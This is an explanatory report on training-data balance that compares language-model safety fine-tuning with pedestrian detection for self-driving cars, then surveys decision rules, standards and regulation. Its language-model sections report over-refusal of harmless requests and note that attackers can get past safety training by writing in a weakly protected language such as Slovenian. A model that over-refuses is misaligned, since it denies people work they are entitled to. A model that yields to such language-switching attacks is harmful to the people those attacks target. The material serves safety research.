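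A small training set with good coverage can do better than a much larger one. A model trained on 2,400 examples that Li and colleagues chose and wrote had 4.4% unsafe answers and 27.7% over-refusal. The same model trained on all 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak, a public collection that also contains harmless requests resembling harmful ones, had 10.7% unsafe answers and 28.5% over-refusal.

### Whether the training method removes the conflict

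Developers also add general data so that the model doesn't forget its other skills. The amount they need depends on the training method. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before safety training, the model had an attack success rate of 40.1% on one benchmark and a mathematics score of 71.2. Full fine-tuning on 4,000 safety examples cut attack success to 0.05% but lowered the mathematics score to 60.4. Adding 12,000 general examples restored only one point in mathematics, and attack success rose to 16.3%. LoRA with the safety examples alone cut attack success to 7.8% and left the mathematics score at 70.2. Mou and colleagues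 argue that LoRA stores the new behavior in directions that barely overlap with those the network already uses.

Training with LoRA may protect a model's skills, but it doesn't prevent over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues used LoRA, and their models refused 84% to 90% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones after training only on the hardest attacks. Menezes and colleagues also used it, and their model needed general data to stop refusing harmless requests. A team that tests only mathematics and general knowledge after safety training would miss over-refusal.

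### Dividing safety examples between languages

Research on balancing groups of people in language models has mostly looked at groups who speak different languages. As with children and adults, the question is whether each language needs its own examples or whether examples in one language also help the model in others.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, collected 2,889 training pairs in each of 12 European languages. Each pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. They used these pairs to train two Llama models to prefer the refusal, after other developers had removed the models' tendency to refuse. The table gives attack success rates for all 12 languages and for the six with the least available training text, including Slovenian and Latvian.

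| Languages in training | Pairs | 8B model, all 12 | 8B model, low-resource six | 70B model, all 12 | 70B model, low-resource six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 equally | 34,668 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

Equal shares of each language were clearly best for the larger model, while training on English alone left Slovenian with an attack success rate of 19.8%. Equal shares were the worst of the four choices for the smaller model, although the paper's text describes them as the best. English alone did better for that model with a twelfth of the data.

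The training sets also differ in size, so the results can't separate the effect of a language's share from that of the amount of data. A team could test this by comparing 2,889 pairs in English with about 240 in each of the 12 languages. The results might still be hard to predict, since removing English from the larger model's balanced set raised attack success in Polish from 0.6% to 8.3% but barely changed it in Czech. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also finds that safety data in high-resource languages contains useful knowledge, but it doesn't reliably carry over to other languages unless training includes some examples in them.

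All the preferred answers in this experiment were refusals, so a low attack success rate could be partly due to the model refusing too much. Sorting requests in 12 languages into ordinary, dangerous, and harmless but dangerous-looking gives 36 combinations of language and type. Balancing refusals across languages covers only the 12 combinations with dangerous requests. A model could then learn to refuse in Latvian without ever seeing a Latvian request that looks dangerous but is harmless. A driving dataset that includes children only on quiet streets has a similar gap.

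### Who bears the cost of refusals

People who use languages other than English do seem to lose more from safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four large models with versions from which developers had removed the tendency to refuse. Both versions answered harmless but sensitive requests in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and another model judged which answer was more helpful. For each language L,

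safety cost of L = P(judge prefers the version without safety training | L)

and the extra cost of a language is its safety cost minus that of English. Comparing two versions of one model separates the effect of safety training from the model's general weakness in a language, though removing refusals afterward is only an approximation of never having trained them.

Safety training usually caused more over-refusal outside English, and many languages also gained less protection from it. Chinese gained about as much protection as English but still had more over-refusal in most of the models. Qwen3 had little over-refusal in several languages, apparently because its safety training hardly worked in them. A team that compared only over-refusal between languages could mistake that for fairness.

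Refusals explain only part of the difference. On the benchmark with the most borderline requests, languages with a higher penalty also had more false refusals. On the other two benchmarks, the gap in refusals was usually close to zero, but the penalty remained. When both versions answered, the answers differed mainly in how practical and complete they were. Yoon and colleagues didn't vary how much safety data each language had, so their main comparison can't show whether a different training mix would close the gap.

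Even a few refusal examples can have side effects across languages. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested ways to repair a model that had become less safe in Korean after harmless fine-tuning. One method mixed 47 refusal examples into the training data, either once or five times each. Both resulting models refused safe requests more often than a model repaired with another method, SafeGrad. The difference was about five points in English, and it also appeared in other languages. The refusal examples came from the same benchmark used for testing, so the safety gains from mixing may look larger than they would on other benchmarks.

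### Harms that depend on local knowledge

Languages can differ in what counts as harmful, as well as in how often a model refuses. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers to write harmful requests in eight languages and label each as global or local. A global harm, such as a request about suicide, is recognizable anywhere. Recognizing a local harm requires cultural knowledge, as with a question in Filipino asking why the Badjao, an indigenous people in the Philippines, shouldn't get an education.

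The researchers trained on six of the languages. They started with 50 global and 50 local requests in each language, used a language model to write variations, and made safety examples 15% of the training mix. They then tried using only one type of harm. The table shows how often models gave harmful responses after two stages of training, first on preferred answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

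| Safety examples used | Local harms in the test | Global harms in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Local examples gave the best results even on global harms. With only the first training stage, local examples still did best on global harms, but by less than two points, and both types together did best on local harms. GPT-4 judged the answers for these figures, and people who rated a sample of the two-stage model's answers found about twice as many harmful ones as GPT-4 did. Aakanksha and colleagues warn that such judges may be poorly calibrated for local harms, so the advantage of local examples is uncertain. But there is no sign that covering local harms made the model worse at refusing global ones.

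Safety training on local harms may also conflict with fairness. If most requests that mention the Badjao in the training data are hateful and paired with refusals, the model may learn to treat the name as a sign of danger. It could then refuse a Badjao student who asks about scholarships. The experiments on toxic comments involved the same kind of misleading clue, which a team could weaken by adding harmless requests that mention the group.

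That risk is inferred from how refusals spread between similar requests. To test it, a team could vary the balance between identity groups and count refusals before and after. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) has a design that would suit this test for any set of groups. It measures refusals of 420 harmful requests and 350 harmless ones after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. In each of five repetitions, every version trains on the same data, so differences in the data can't explain a difference between balancing settings. A team studying identity or dialect would also need to write the same test requests for each group.

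### How far the comparison with driving goes

The main similarity to end-to-end driving systems is that examples compete for influence over one network. The Manacá researchers didn't delete any general data, but adding refusals cut its share by almost four-fifths. Both fields also need to test for false alarms, because a model that refuses everything or a car that never moves would get a perfect score on a test that counts only unsafe behavior. And in both, some combinations are nearly absent from ordinary data, such as children in danger at night or borderline requests in Latvian.

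Adding missing examples takes far less work with text than with driving footage. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned harmful requests into templates, translated them, and filled in the blanks with local names and things. The same template can produce a dangerous request or a harmless one, and their dataset covers 60 languages. Driving teams have to search their logs for rare scenes, and they can't turn a clip of an adult into a reliable clip of a child with a simple edit. A language-model team can therefore often add the examples it lacks instead of choosing between them. It still has to watch each kind of example's share of the data, because refusals that were easy to produce upset the balance in Manacá.

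Translation doesn't guarantee coverage. Neuwinger and colleagues found that some attacks failed in English but succeeded when translated, and that versions with local details exposed more failures.

The comparison fails most seriously when users want the dangerous output. Attackers try different wordings and languages until one works, whereas children don't look for clothes that hide them from a detector. In the four-cell driving example, the harm from each cell depended on how often the car met it, but an attacker can choose the cell. The larger Llama model trained only on English refusals had an average attack success rate of 5.1%, but an attacker who knew its weakness could write in Slovenian and succeed 19.8% of the time. With equal shares of all 12 languages, the highest rate in any language was 1.5%.

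For attacks, the least-protected language matters more than the average across languages, however few people speak it. Raising its share of the safety data improves both fairness and hazard coverage, because it protects that language's speakers and closes a route that anyone can use to attack the model. The total harm from over-refusal, by contrast, depends on how often people make harmless requests in each language, so a team that looks only at that total would still neglect the smallest language groups.

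## How developers and regulators weigh the two aims

A team that knew exactly how each training mix would affect each cell would still have to decide which results it preferred. Four decision rules are common candidates, and each can lead to a different mix.

### Four rules applied to one table

Suppose a team trains a detector on each of four equally sized data mixes. Hazardous scenes make up half of each mix, and only the share of children varies. As in the earlier four-cell example, children are 3% of the pedestrians the car meets, 1% of encounters are hazardous, and a miss in a hazardous scene does 100 times as much harm as a miss in an ordinary one. The miss rates below are invented, and the last column gives total harm relative to the best mix.

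| Children in training | Adult, ordinary | Child, ordinary | Adult, hazard | Child, hazard | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 5% | 14% | 11% | 25% | 1.02 |
| 40% | 7% | 12% | 13% | 20% | 1.25 |
| 70% | 13% | 13% | 21% | 21% | 2.08 |

A team that wants the least expected harm picks the 9% mix, on the grounds that fewer people get hurt and every injury counts the same, whoever suffers it. Of every million pedestrians the car meets, 9,700 are adults in danger and 300 are children in danger. Anyone who prefers the 20% mix has to justify missing 97 more of those adults than the 9% mix would in order to miss 45 fewer of those children.

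A team that wants the best worst-group performance, treating each cell as a group, picks the 40% mix, because no cell there has a miss rate above 20%. This rule gives priority to the people the system serves worst. It also requires no estimates of how often each situation occurs or how much harm a miss does, and such estimates may be badly wrong. But it sets no limit on how much worse detection can get for everyone else. Per million pedestrians, a detector trained on the 40% mix misses 15 fewer children in danger and 194 more adults than one trained on the 20% mix.

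The third rule sets a minimum standard for every group and then minimizes harm among the mixes that meet it. If the team allows no miss rate above 25%, three mixes qualify, and the 20% mix does the least harm. This protects a small group from a very bad result without accepting unlimited losses elsewhere, and an outsider can check whether the team has met the standard. However, the choice of mix depends heavily on the limit. A limit of 40% would lead back to the 9% mix, and a limit of 20% would lead to the 40% mix. At 19% no mix qualifies, so the team would need more data, better sensors or a slower car.

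Only the 70% mix gives adults and children equal error rates in both kinds of scene. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with this detector, so on this view none of them should face a higher risk because of how a company chose its data. Requiring equal error rates also stops a company from advertising an improvement that helped only the majority.

### Levelling down and hidden burdens

The 70% mix is worse than the 40% mix in every cell, including both cells for children. The team has reached equality by making everyone worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the usual fairness measures lead to this by default, because they reward a developer for closing a gap whether the worse-off group does better or the better-off group does worse.

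The paper's alternative is a "minimum rate constraint", a threshold that every group must reach. For example, a detector could be required to find at least 75% of the real pedestrians in each group. Making the detector worse for adults brings no group closer to that threshold, so the developer gains nothing by it. In a demonstration on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, enforcing equal selection rates caused levelling down. Trading each group's minimum selection rate against accuracy produced equal rates without levelling down.

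That demonstration adjusted the outputs of trained classifiers, not their training mix. A driving team would struggle to do the same by giving children a lower confidence threshold, since the detector would first have to identify a faint figure as a child. When the amount of training data is fixed, a minimum standard can also worsen results for other groups. In the table, the result for adults in danger drops one point when the team moves from the 9% mix to the 20% mix.

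Supporters of equality can answer the objection by first discarding any mix that leaves everyone worse off than another mix would. That removes the 70% mix. Of the remaining three, the 40% mix has the smallest gaps, so here the amended rule gives the same result as the worst-group rule.

Minimizing average harm has the opposite problem. Under the 9% mix, the detector misses children in danger four times as often as adults in danger, yet those children account for only 7% of total harm. Lowering their miss rate from 40% to 25% would barely change the total. The burden on them is largely preventable, but preventing it would increase overall harm by 2%.

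The ranking also depends on counting a child's injury the same as an adult's. If the team counted it about 1.5 times as heavily, perhaps because a child has more years of life to lose, the 20% mix would do less harm than the 9% mix. A minimum standard is probably the easiest rule to defend when a small rise in total harm brings a large improvement for a small group, as it does here. The case is much weaker when the rise is closer to the 25% caused by the 40% mix.

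### What companies disclose

There is little public evidence about which of these rules companies follow. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) both draw on seven group interviews with 19 people at five companies, apparently the same people. The interviewers asked how requirements for a driving function relate to requirements for its data and labels. They say they can't disclose "specific details about ways of working" because the information is sensitive. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) reports 14 interviews at six companies, including a carmaker, suppliers and annotation specialists. These studies aimed to learn how teams specify and label data, not how they divide a budget between groups and hazards.

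Developers' papers, such as those on Waymo's and Motional's logs, give far more detail on how researchers found hazards than on who appears in the data.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a data selection process at the chipmaker Qualcomm. The process first looks for scenes that meet the dataset's requirements and should improve the model on particular classes or scenarios, then for unusual examples. Typical requirements include a minimum number of distinct objects and set amounts of driving by country, weather, time of day and type of road. This is a little like meeting a minimum standard and then minimizing harm, except that the minimums apply to the data and not to error rates. The listed requirements don't mention pedestrians' age or disability.

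Most of the rest of their paper is advice, not a record of what the industry does. No developer seems to publish the share of children in its training data, its miss rate for each age group, or how much ordinary driving data it gave up to make room for hazards.

### Standards for training data

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, includes properties that a dataset should have. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine of them, including completeness, representativeness and independence. A complete dataset covers the conditions in which the car will operate, including safety-critical situations. For example, a dataset with no night scenes is incomplete if the car will drive at night.

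Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If a representative dataset is one that matches natural frequencies, it will contain very few children in danger, but a complete dataset needs enough of them to train and test on. A team could satisfy both aims by rebalancing its training data and keeping a separate test set in natural proportions, along with extra test examples for rare cases.

Independence means that information doesn't leak from the training data into the test data. Teams violate it when they put consecutive frames of one video in both sets, or collect both sets on the same streets. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on online mapping which found that nuScenes and another dataset revisit the same places in training and testing. In that research, scores dropped significantly once the locations were separated. The risk is greatest in a cell with few examples. If a team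 has 30 clips of children in danger, and several show the same child, a careless split could put that child in both sets and make the detector look much better than it is.

Two broader standards also apply to driving systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from a design's limits rather than a fault, as when a working detector fails to recognize a person. UL 4600 covers the safety case, the structured argument that an autonomous product is safe enough to use. A team could present its results for each cell as evidence under either standard.

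### The missing test of children at night

Rules on automatic emergency braking require tests of the finished car, not of its training data. They still influence the training mix, because manufacturers have a strong reason to collect examples of whatever the tests include.

In the United States, the federal rule *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in the eCFR, requires the car to brake in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian mannequin. In a daylight test, a child mannequin crosses from behind two parked vehicles as the car approaches at 10 to 50 km/h. The tests in darkness use only the adult mannequin.

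UN Regulation 152, which the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* reproduces, tests pedestrian response with a child target but no adult one. The child crosses in full view under lighting above 2,000 lux, which rules out night. A passenger car approaching at 60 km/h can pass even if it hits the target at 35 km/h. For other conditions, the manufacturer must show that the system doesn't switch off or change its behavior unreasonably, and the testing body may check this.

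The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US group that rates cars, runs a third test. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, a child dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight, and adult dummies appear in the dark. (Cars that rely only on radar may take every test by day.)

| Test | Adult, day | Adult, dark | Child, day | Child, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Standard 127 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
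| UN Regulation 152 | No | No | Yes | No |
| IIHS rating | No | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three tests includes a child in the dark, where the detectors in the study by Li and colleagues missed 63% of children. Children and darkness each appear somewhere in the US and IIHS tests, but never together. A training set can have the same gap even when its totals look balanced. In principle, a manufacturer could pass all three tests without having any children at night in its training data.

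The US rule includes two tests for false alarms. At 80 km/h, the car must drive over a steel plate in one test and between two parked vehicles in the other, without braking sharply. Neither test includes a pedestrian, so a car could pass both even if it braked for every child on the sidewalk because its training data contained many children in danger.

Darkness is already a problem for manufacturers of cars with automatic emergency braking. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the main deadline for Standard 127, which covers the technology, from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in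 New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the regulator had estimated the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. It also quotes the head of the carmakers' association, who predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

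The UN may fill part of the gap. In September 2025, Germany proposed work on braking for pedestrians at night (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations*, 2025). A working group formed in January 2026 and had draft requirements on its agenda by September (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2026). If those requirements use only an adult target, braking for children at night will remain untested.

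Canada's representative told the same UN meeting in January that clothing affects performance, and that systems did best with blue pants and a black shirt. Developers could therefore tune a system to the clothes of a test mannequin without making it equally good at finding real people. Another participant warned that broader tests could increase false alarms.

### What EU law requires and permits

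The EU's AI Act regulates training data more directly. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. But this duty doesn't apply directly to road vehicles. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Only a few articles apply to high-risk systems in products listed in Section B of Annex I, which includes motor vehicles, and Article 10 is not among them. Some of the articles that do apply amend vehicle law so that the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules for AI in cars. Those rules could extend the data duties to carmakers.

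The amendments also widen the permission to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. Under the new Article 4a, providers of high-risk systems may process such data if they can't detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. Providers of other AI systems and models, such as many language models, may do the same for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. Article 4a doesn't require these other providers to look for bias.

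EU privacy law's special category of "sensitive" data includes ethnic origin and health, but not age or gender. A team that labels pedestrians as children or adults therefore doesn't need this permission, though ordinary privacy law still applies. Labels for skin tone or wheelchair use are more likely to need it.

It is doubtful that a carmaker can rely on Article 4a. The article is not on the short list of those that apply to high-risk systems in vehicles, so, read literally, neither the duty to look for bias nor the special permission to use sensitive data for that purpose covers these systems. Even where the permission applies, its conditions are awkward for this work. They restrict access by other parties, and sending images to an annotation firm may count as giving such access. If a company deletes the labels after correcting one model, it can't use them to test the next.

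### A procedure for choosing the mix

A team can combine a minimum standard with least harm in six steps. The procedure below joins methods from separate studies, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

The team should first define the cells, including combinations that the logs and the official tests lack, such as children at night. If it sees results before doing this, it may be tempted to merge a cell with poor results into a better one.

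The team should next measure the miss rate in each cell on separate test examples, along with false alarms in each kind of scene. It should allow for chance when applying a limit. If a detector misses 20 of 100 children, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 28%, so the team can't conclude that the detector meets a 25% limit. If the detector misses 80 of 400, the plausible maximum is about 24%, and it passes.

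The third step is to estimate how much adding data would help by doing small training runs with different shares of each cell. If extra examples of children barely change how often the detector misses them, the team should look for another cause, such as the camera's resolution. If the detector finds people but the car still hits them, the hazard clips belong in the planner's training data.

Then set the floors, meaning the minimum standard for each cell. The team should choose them from what a miss would do on the road, and write down its reasons before it trains the final system. In the scaling model from earlier, a limit L on a cell's error translates into a minimum number of examples:

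n_min = (σ² / (L − r))^(1/p)

where r is the part of the error that more examples from that cell can't reduce. If r is as large as L, no amount of data will be enough.

To allocate the budget, the team first gives each cell the share that minimizes total harm. It then raises any cell below its minimum to that minimum and divides the rest of the budget among the other cells using the same harm formula. If this pushes another cell below its minimum, the team repeats the step. The table shows the results for the earlier budget of 100,000 examples, with p = 0.5, σ² = 1 and, for simplicity, r = 0.

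| Limit on error in every cell | Examples in each of the two child cells | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 4,500 | 1.00 |
| 0.012 | 6,944 | 1.01 |
| 0.010 | 10,000 | 1.03 |
| 0.008 | 15,625 | 1.10 |
| 0.0063 | 25,000 | 1.27 |

Without a limit, the error for children is 0.015. Cutting it by a third raises total harm by 3%, but further cuts raise harm much more steeply. At a limit of 0.0063, all four cells are the same size, and the team would need a larger budget to meet a stricter limit. The calculation is based on the team finding 10,000 different examples of children in danger. If the team has only 30, it may have to meet the standard in another way, such as by making the vehicle drive more slowly wherever children are likely to be hidden.

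Finally, the team retrains the system and retests every cell, including those whose share didn't change. Adding examples of one group can worsen detection of another, as happened to cyclists in the earlier experiment with simulated wheelchair users. The retest should include simulated drives as well as measuring miss rates. If a cell still fails, the team updates its estimates and divides the data again. It should keep some test examples unused until the end, because repeatedly adjusting the mix to pass the same test will eventually fit the mix to that test.
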